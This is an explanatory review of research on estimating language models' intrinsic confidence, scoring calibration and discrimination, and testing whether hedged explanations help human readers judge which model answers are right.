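# Can language models match their explanations to their own confidence, and which readers does it help?

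## How a model's confidence is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google build chat assistants on these models, and people ask the assistants about topics such as medicine, law and homework. The assistant usually explains its answer. Some answers are wrong, but they tend to sound as authoritative as the right ones, so the wording does little to help readers tell them apart.

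While a language model produces an answer, it computes probabilities that are higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. These probabilities are often a better guide to whether the answer is right than its wording is. One question is whether prompting or training can get a model to put this information into its own explanations, without a second program that reads the probabilities and edits the text. Another is which readers would benefit, since a doctor and a patient may use the sentence "I am not certain about the dose" quite differently. Answering either question requires measuring the model's confidence, and researchers have several methods for this, which do not always give the same result.

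### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of words that are often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Picking a token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls it. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

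Because of sampling, a model can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. With identical instructions each time, the model sometimes named the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect.

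Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the rest to changes in server load. Computers round off as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the 
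size of the batch changes the order of the sums. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Any single answer is one sample from the range of answers a model could give. A model's intrinsic confidence is how sure it is of an answer, estimated from its token probabilities, its internal states or how often its repeated answers agree. Its expressed confidence is the confidence stated or implied in its text, which is normally all the reader sees.

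### Four ways to estimate intrinsic confidence

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. With multiple-choice questions this is simple. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, looked up the probabilities that two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to one. If C then has 0.46, the model's confidence in C is 0.46. For an answer in free text, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the standard formula, a product over the tokens a₁ to a_L of the answer:

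confidence = P(a₁ | x, r) × P(a₂ | x, r, a₁) × … × P(a_L | x, r, a₁, …, a_L₋₁)

Here x is the question and r is any reasoning the model wrote before answering. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.73. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Farquhar and colleagues find that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical support. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The formula also takes the reasoning as given, so a model can assign a high probability to its final number even when the derivation is unreliable.

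Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022) tested token probabilities as a measure of confidence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the lettered options, the probability that the largest models gave a multiple-choice answer closely matched how often answers with that probability were right. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the match much worse. Models trained further on human feedback, the step that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

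For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model grade its own answers. After the model answers, a new prompt shows it the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researcher then reads the probability of "A", which they named P(True). Because P(True) concerns the content of the answer, alternative wordings matter less. Without worked examples in the prompt, the method did poorly, and P(True) sat near 50% for typical answers. Twenty graded examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks so did a list of other answers the model had sampled for the same question. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) still uses much the same prompt. Although the researcher gets P(True) by asking the model, it counts as intrinsic confidence because it measures the probability behind the word, which could be 0.55 or 0.99 for the same written "True".

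Another approach ignores single probabilities and looks at whether repeated answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring the spread over the groups. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The spread is an entropy, which in its simplest version is

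entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the samples in group c. Suppose that seven of ten samples name G12C and three name G12D. The agreement is 0.7 and the entropy 0.61. Ten matching answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones 2.30. Generating ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one, and the grouping can go wrong: in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers. There is also a deeper limit. A model that repeats a popular misconception ten times out of ten looks perfectly certain.

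The last method uses the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Using questions with known answers, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that is often just a weighted sum, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer will be right. In an early version of this approach, Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be right. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies a probe to the hidden state at the end of a programming task's description, before the model has written any code.

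The choice among these methods often depends on what access one has to the model. Of the 27 confidence-estimation methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 need token probabilities or hidden states, and the other 11 need only the model's output. Repeated sampling also needs only the output if one counts answers, so anyone who can use a chat service can apply it.

### Confidence that the reader can see

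A model can express its confidence as a number or in words. Researchers get a number by asking the model for one. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, they show the model a question with its own response and ask for a confidence score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain").

Language models express confidence in words mainly through hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "possibly" that mark a claim as uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain an answer about two colliding carts in several styles. One version contains only the hedge "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Others begin with a hedge and then give a rationale, the reasons for the answer, which here concern velocity and momentum. The hedge and the rationale can convey different levels of confidence, since a long and fluent rationale may sound confident even after an uncertain opening.

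To compare words with probabilities, researchers have to turn the words into a number. They usually use decisiveness, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader would think the claim is true from the wording alone. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a second language model score the wording, using examples from studies of how people interpret hedges. On short texts, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88. Faithfulness is how closely decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right.

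The confidence numbers that small models state are a poor measure of their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. Answers in the three formats barely correlated (0.13, −0.07 and 0.25). Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

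The choice format gave one point for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one, so a model should pass only when its confidence is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of 90 or more. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, and the leading systems of 2026 may well be more consistent. Still, a stated confidence is generated text, and the wording of the prompt can change it.

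### Scoring the confidence

Once every answer has a confidence attached, from whatever source, researchers ask how good the confidences are. Three scores do most of the work.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

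ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The result depends on how one divides the predictions into confidence bins. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, one probe has an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation. The formula in Steyvers and colleagues' paper gives ties no credit, which matters when many answers share the same confidence value.

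The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

A example with ten answers shows why one score is not enough. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. If this system, Model A, answers ten questions and gets six right, all ten answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and share right are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. Every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

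Model B also gets six answers right. It gives 0.9 to five answers, of which four are right, and 0.3 to the other five, of which two are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in both bins (0.9 against 0.8, and 0.3 against 0.4), so the ECE is 0.1. For the AUC, pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10, and the lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

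Model B is worse calibrated than Model A, but its confidence scores are more informative. A reader with time to check five answers could check the five that Model B marked 0.3 and find three of the four errors. With Model A she would have to choose at random and could expect to find two. Model B also has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.24. Its calibration is easy to fix, since relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.3 as 0.4 reduces its ECE to 0 without changing its AUC. Relabelling can't make Model A's scores more informative, because every answer has the same score.

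The Brier score splits into three parts that show this. It equals the uncertainty of the task (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here), plus a calibration penalty, minus resolution, which grows as the bins differ more in their share of right answers. Model A's penalty and resolution are both zero. Model B has a penalty of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.04.

Ghosh and colleagues found something close to Model A in real data. They had all three kinds of signal for 842 questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly.

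| Signal | ECE (ten bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best expected calibration error (ECE) but scores worst on every other measure, so ranking the signals by ECE alone would select the least informative one. After recalibration, stated confidence stayed close to the models' average success rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.5.

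### How well the estimators do

Farquhar and colleagues compared estimators across 30 combinations of task and model. The average AUC was 0.79 for agreement by meaning, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for both plain token-sequence entropy and a classifier on hidden states. Their models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the order may have changed. Yona and colleagues, who also reviewed later work, put most results on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, which is well above chance but too low to flag errors reliably. In their simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, cutting a model's errors from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of its correct answers.

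Probes can score higher, but it is harder to tell what they are detecting. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reached 0.88, against 0.66 for a predictor that saw only the prompt's length, which is a rather weak baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds question difficulty to the comparison. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states then contribute little across questions, although they still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well in nine of eleven tests on factual recall, measured at the first layer where the probe worked. Such a probe may have learned which questions are hard in general. A reader could use that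 too, but it is less informative than a signal specific to this model and this answer.

A confidence predictor may also be less accurate outside the subject it was trained on. The one that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on completing passages of text.

The estimators can also disagree on the same text. Gani and colleagues applied three of them to the working that reasoning models write before answering. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 with a method that combines hidden states and token probabilities, 0.70 with repeated sampling, and 0.61 with token probabilities alone. Part of the spread comes from scaling, because the last method divides its raw score by eight and caps it at 1 to fit the range from 0 to 1. But a sentence with a decisiveness of 0.8 would look faithful by the first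 estimate and overconfident by the last, so a claim that a model's words match its confidence holds only for the estimator used.

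## What readers believe after reading a model's explanation

Someone using a chat assistant normally sees none of these estimates and has to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this in a January 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, comparing the model's intrinsic confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who had read its explanations. The models are now old: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that the paper mostly calls GPT-4o.

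### The experiment

The researchers recruited 301 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were native English speakers living in the United States, and their median age was 34. Each participant read the model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's confidence scores.

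GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test with questions from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions with answers of a word or two. Intrinsic confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter for the multiple-choice questions, and P(True) for the trivia.

The questions were harder for the models than a random sample would have been, because the researchers chose them to cover the whole range of intrinsic confidence about evenly. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. GPT-3.5 dropped from 63% on the full test to 55%, but PaLM 2 got about half right either way. So a participant who expected a chat assistant to get 85% of trivia questions right would have looked overconfident in this experiment, even though that estimate was reasonable for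 GPT-4o mini in general.

To produce a default explanation, the researchers told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. The prompt didn't mention uncertainty. Justifying a fixed answer is a slightly different task from answering and explaining in one go. Of the 301 participants, 122 read default explanations and the other 179 read explanations with added hedges.

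### The discrimination gap and the calibration gap

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. People who read the default explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

The true gap may be a little smaller, because the paper's AUC formula gives ties no credit, and people asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers, which produces ties. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, the readers' scores came out too low. The ratings are online, so anyone can check this.

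Yona and colleagues use the similar phrase "discriminative gap" for the distance between a model's own confidence signal and perfect separation. That gap adds to the one between the model and its readers. In this study, the model's confidence fell short of a perfect 1 by about a quarter, and readers fell short of the model by about another sixth. Even if an explanation conveyed all the information in the model's confidence, readers would only reach 0.75 to 0.78.

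The calibration gap is the same comparison made with expected calibration error (ECE). ECE was 0.10 for GPT-3.5's own confidence and 0.26 for its readers' confidence. For PaLM 2, the figures were 0.15 and 0.29. Most of the readers' error was overconfidence. On the trivia questions, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.14 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for its readers. But ECE ignores the direction of an error, and GPT-4o mini was mostly underconfident. On a second measure, which counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

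Using hard questions probably inflated the calibration gap, for the reason given above. It affects the discrimination gap much less, because someone who trusts chat assistants too much on every question can still rate the right answers above the wrong ones.

People can also learn to correct for an overconfident source. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) had 200 people judge a simulated AI over 50 rounds. In each round, participants saw an animation of coloured dots, the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and were immediately shown whether it was. When the AI was overconfident, participants judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. The group for whom high confidence meant a wrong answer reached only 69%, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern.

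Li and Steyvers had built confidence numbers that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so people could learn a lot from them. Default explanations are much less informative. The earlier study also gave its participants no feedback, so they couldn't adjust. Readers of a real assistant would probably become less overconfident with experience, but it's doubtful that they would get much better at spotting wrong answers unless the text contained clues about which ones were wrong.

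### Hedges and length

The 179 participants in the second experiment read nine types of explanation, which combined three opening phrases ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and contained only the opening phrase and the answer. Each question appeared about equally often in each type, however confident the model was, so at this stage the opening phrases did not indicate whether the answer was right.

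For all three models, readers still gave lower ratings after "not sure" than after "somewhat sure", and lower ratings after "somewhat sure" than after "sure". The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was above 100 for every comparison. A value above 10 counts as strong evidence for an effect, and a value below a third counts as moderate evidence that there is none.

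Part of this effect may come from the rationale, because the prompts changed that too. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it was not sure that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. They do have the same velocity, but the long version raised the possibility that they were moving in different directions, and the short version ended with a different, wrong answer. A reader who lost confidence in these answers could have been reacting to the bad physics. The nine-word versions don't have this problem because they give no reasons.

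Longer explanations raised readers' confidence. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones and above 100 for short explanations against the bare hedge. The first comparison is the better test of length, because the bare hedge also lacks a rationale. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare hedge, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference. Both AUCs are below the 0.59 for default explanations, as expected when the hedges are unrelated to the truth. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read shallowly and took length as a sign of quality.

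Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested the effect of explanation length with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems with explanations by the model, and planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the explanations. Participants spotted the wrong conclusion an estimated 54% of the time when the explanation was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. If these differences are due to length, longer explanations are not always more convincing. But the estimates are very uncertain (the range for medium length runs from 36% to 71%), and each length had only two or three flawed explanations, so differences between the problems could easily account for the result.

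### Matching the hedge to the model's confidence

Once it was clear that hedges change what readers believe, the researchers asked what would happen if the hedge depended on the model's intrinsic confidence, p. They used a simple rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂:

- "I am not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "I am somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "I am sure" if p > θ₂

The researchers tested this rule on the ratings they already had, without running a new experiment. They kept only the ratings from participants who had seen the hedge that the rule would have picked. For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. If the model's confidence in an answer was 0.46, they kept the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure" and dropped those from people who had read the other two hedges for that question. A filter like this keeps about a third of all ratings.

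A further experiment, with 81 new participants, tested less formulaic hedges. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations as if they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. The researchers filtered the ratings in the same way.

| Score and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default | Readers, matched hedges | Readers, matched rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.678 |
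| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | not tested |
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.158 |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.195 |
| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | not tested |

Both gaps narrowed for every model. The matched hedges closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap, which is a lot for one opening phrase with three settings. The rule was close to having only two settings, since the "somewhat sure" band covered just 0.1 to 0.2 of the confidence scale. Readers of GPT-4o mini ended up better calibrated than the model's own confidence scores, probably because its explanations opened with "I am sure" whenever its confidence was above 0.60, which makes up for its underconfidence.

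The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on the same ratings they then reported, so the figures in the table are somewhat too favorable. They also tried many other thresholds. Across all of them, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an average AUC of 0.65 and an average ECE of 0.20. Both were still better than with default explanations, but the evidence for a higher AUC was at least moderate for only about half of the settings.

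Every participant saw a mixture in which "I am not sure" was as likely to come with a confident answer as with a doubtful one, although the announcement from UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, describes a second experiment in which the uncertainty language was linked to the model's confidence. Filtering the existing ratings therefore cannot show how readers would respond if they saw only hedges that matched the model's confidence. They might come to rely on the hedges more, which could make the benefit larger, but they might also stop noticing a phrase that opens every reply.

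The models also did not match the hedges to their confidence themselves. A working version of the method would need one prompt to get the answer and its probability, and a second to tell the model how sure to sound. An outside program would choose the second prompt based on the probability.

### Readers' own answers

After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants gave their own answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Participants working with GPT-3.5 got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model, and those working with PaLM 2 got 45% right, compared with 47% for the model.

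When participants overruled the model, its answer had been right only 39% of the time, well below its average, so they had some sense of where it was weak. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time. A person who doubts one of four options still has to pick among the other three, and these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do it.

Matching the hedges to the model's confidence did not help with this. In the filtered data, readers were better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, but their own answers were no more accurate than before. (A later section deals with the conditions under which better-calibrated readers also make better decisions.)

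Participants who thought they knew more about a subject did not clearly do better. At the end of the session, participants estimated what share of similar questions on each topic they would get right on their own, and the researchers split them into two groups at 50%. With GPT-3.5, the group with higher estimates had an AUC of 0.600 and the other group 0.579, and a Bayes factor below 1 gave no evidence of a real difference. Their calibration errors were nearly identical, at 0.289 and 0.292. The results with PaLM 2 were similar.

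This is weak evidence about experts. Participants' median estimate of their own accuracy ranged from 30% in high-school physics to 45% in high-school world history, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Someone who expected to get 55% of the physics questions right would count as knowledgeable in this comparison. Nobody tested whether these estimates were accurate.

### Evidence from newer models

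Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The closest study is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether each of eight answers was correct (four were) and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Participants also rated their confidence, but the main results use the yes-or-no judgments and don't include calibration error.

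Each of the five groups had 25 people. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74% and 58%. The AUC of a yes-or-no judgment is half the sum of one and the difference between the two acceptance rates, which gives 0.53 without the explanation and 0.58 with it. The 0.58 is close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found, with a much stronger model and different questions.

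Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind, and the model's written-out working, persuade readers without informing them, but their results support a weaker claim. The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. With the full working, acceptance of right answers rose to 75% and acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. Readers accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47%, when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer. Each of these percentages comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could well be chance. Readers still accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

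For each problem, participants also said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. When they knew the answer, they judged 80% of the model's answers correctly without an explanation and 77% with one supporting the model's answer. When they could not solve the problem, they judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 51% with one. These groups were probably small, since the researchers had picked problems that most participants could not do. Still, knowing the subject made far more difference than having the explanation, and this difference is hard to see in a study where almost everyone is a novice.

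### Two open questions

The matching method needed an outside program to read the model's confidence and choose the prompt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest next getting the model to produce, in a single step, an explanation that fits its confidence, but their study doesn't show whether this is possible. The models had usable confidence but still wrote overconfident explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes, which they didn't test: training on human preferences and a tendency to justify an answer after writing it.

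Later work from the same group suggests that training can partly solve this problem. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to state its confidence as a number. On trivia questions, its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.07. The gains do not always carry over to other subjects. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training on three sets of questions raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.72 on one of them, a harder version of MMLU, but only from 0.55 to 0.58 on legal questions outside the training data. Giving an accurate confidence number after an answer is also much simpler than writing a paragraph whose hedges and reasons both fit the model's confidence.

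It is also unknown whether hedges help readers who know the subject. A novice who reads "I am not sure that the answer is A" learns that A is doubtful but has little idea what to choose instead. A physicist could work out the velocity of the carts herself, and she could use the hedge to decide which answers to check. But she might have caught the error anyway, in which case the hedge would add nothing. To find out, researchers would have to test participants' knowledge of the subject and show them hedges that match the model's confidence.

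## Faithful, calibrated and discriminating uncertainty

Being honest about uncertainty can mean being calibrated, discriminating or faithful. ECE measures calibration and AUC measures discrimination, both by comparing the model's confidence with whether its answers are correct. Faithfulness needs a separate score because it compares the confidence expressed in the model's text with the model's own confidence.

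### Scoring one answer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the score that later work usually builds on. They treat a response as a list of claims. Asked about Barack Obama, a model might state flatly that he is an American politician and add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Each claim has a decisiveness and an intrinsic confidence. To get the confidence, they had the model answer the same question 20 more times and counted the answers that contradicted the claim:

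confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all sampled answers)

Counting contradictions is more lenient than grouping answers by meaning. Suppose half the answers to a question about Obama's birthplace are "Hawaii" and half are "Honolulu, Hawaii". Grouping by meaning separates them because "Hawaii" doesn't imply "Honolulu, Hawaii", so the model appears uncertain. But the answers don't contradict each other, so counting contradictions gives a confidence of 1.

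The faithfulness of a single claim is then

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

and a response gets the average over its claims. Say a reader would give the flat claim about Obama's job a probability of 1 and the hedged birth year 0.5. If all 20 samples agree about the job and two of them contradict the year, the confidences are 1 and 0.9. The claims score 1 and 0.6, and the response scores 0.8. Without the hedge, the birth year would score 0.9 and the response 0.95. So needless hedging lowers the score just as missing hedges do. The year in which Obama was actually born doesn't enter the calculation at all.

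Other papers use "faithful" differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls an expression of confidence faithful if learning the right answer would cause little surprise, so it compares the expression with the truth. In research on reasoning models, "faithful" often means that the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Scoring a whole model

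Averaging faithfulness over many answers gives the mean faithful generation score, or MFG. A confident model can score well on this measure without ever hedging. If a model never hedges, every claim has a decisiveness of 1, so each answer's faithfulness equals its confidence, and the MFG equals the model's average confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works, the highest average confidence of any model in the 2024 study was about 0.8, so a model with that confidence that never hedged would get an MFG of about 0.8.

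Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, corrects for this. One sorts the answers into ten equal bins by intrinsic confidence, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the ten results, so that a bin with five answers counts as much as a bin with five hundred. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95. The average is 0.5. With v for intrinsic confidence, spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same result is

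∫₀¹ (1 − |1 − v|) dv = ∫₀¹ v dv = 0.5

Yona, Aharoni and Geva use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has nothing to do with the model's confidence. It is the right baseline for flat assertion, but other kinds of uninformative wording do better. A model that gives every claim the same decisiveness d has a cMFG of

0.5 + d(1 − d)

which is 0.5 when d is 1, but 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model that presented every answer as a coin toss would therefore score 0.75 and give its readers no information. Random decisiveness, spread evenly between 0 and 1, scores 0.67.

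In their 2026 paper, Yona, Geva and Matias put the best current models between 0.5 and 0.7. A model could move through that range just by hedging more, without putting the hedges on the answers it is less sure of. The 2024 results seem to fit this pattern. The researchers tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and on questions that people had typed into a search engine. When told to answer in one sentence, none of the models hedged, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges on uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the highest score in the study. Adding four worked examples to that prompt lowered the score to 0.53. Even in two of the best combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

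Asking a model to hedge could also change the answer itself. When asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, a model answered "Harold Pinter" under the plain prompt and "probably Alex van Warmerdam" under the prompt with examples.

cMFG has another weakness, which Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, set out to fix. Many models use only part of the confidence scale. Take a model that never hedges and whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1. Six of the ten bins are empty. If the researcher skips them, cMFG is 0.80, and if she counts them as zero, it is 0.32. Bins with only two or three answers also make the result unstable.

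Their refinement, cMFG*, puts the same number of answers in each bin, so no bin is empty, and weights each bin by how much of the confidence scale it covers. Suppose half of this model's answers have confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 and the other half between 0.9 and 1, spread evenly within each range. With two bins, the average faithfulness is 0.75 in the lower bin and 0.95 in the upper one. The lower bin covers three quarters of the full range, so cMFG* is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.80, compared with a plain average of 0.85.

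The drawback of this stability is that the baseline depends on the range of a model's confidence. A model that never hedges gets a cMFG* equal to the midpoint of that range, here 0.80. If the same model made every answer sound 80% likely, it would score 0.90. Gani and colleagues adopted cMFG* because the confidence of reasoning models often falls in a narrow range, but a high score is least informative when the range is narrow. To interpret a high score, a reader needs to know the range and preferably the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

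### Three imaginary models

The targets come apart easily. Imagine three models that each answer ten questions:

- The repeater gives the same answer however often one asks, and states it flatly. Six of its answers are right.
- The uniform hedger also gets six right. It words every answer as 60% likely, although its intrinsic confidence is 0.9 for five answers and 0.3 for the other five.
- The waverer gets nine right. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.7 for five answers, all of them right, and 0.5 for the other five, of which four are right. Its hedges match these values.

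| Model | Mean faithfulness | ECE of its wording | AUC of its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Uniform hedger | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Waverer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

The repeater is perfectly faithful and wrong four times out of ten. Yona, Aharoni and Geva defend such a model with a thought experiment. A model trained on posts from conspiracy channels has learned a false claim and is confident in it. Calibration may require the model to hedge the claim heavily, which they count as a loss of truthfulness because it would misrepresent the model's confidence. This is a reasonable view of honesty, but it does little for a reader who believes the false claim. Calibrated wording wouldn't help much either. If the repeater presented all ten answers as 60% likely, its ECE would fall to 0 and its faithfulness to 0.6, but the reader still wouldn't know which four were wrong.

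The uniform hedger is calibrated even though its wording hides differences in its confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva argue that a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has to hedge them all equally to be calibrated, which makes the hedges useless. In this example, faithful wording would distinguish the answers held at 0.9 confidence from those held at 0.3. If four of the answers at 0.9 and two of those at 0.3 are right, as with Model B in the earlier example, the AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If three are right in each group, it stays at 0.5.

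The waverer's wording is underconfident, as GPT-4o mini's mostly was on trivia. Readers who took its hedges at face value would expect six right answers instead of nine, and might discard correct ones. They could still use the hedges to rank its answers quite well. Relabelling 0.7 as 1 and 0.5 as 0.8 would make the wording perfectly calibrated but no longer faithful.

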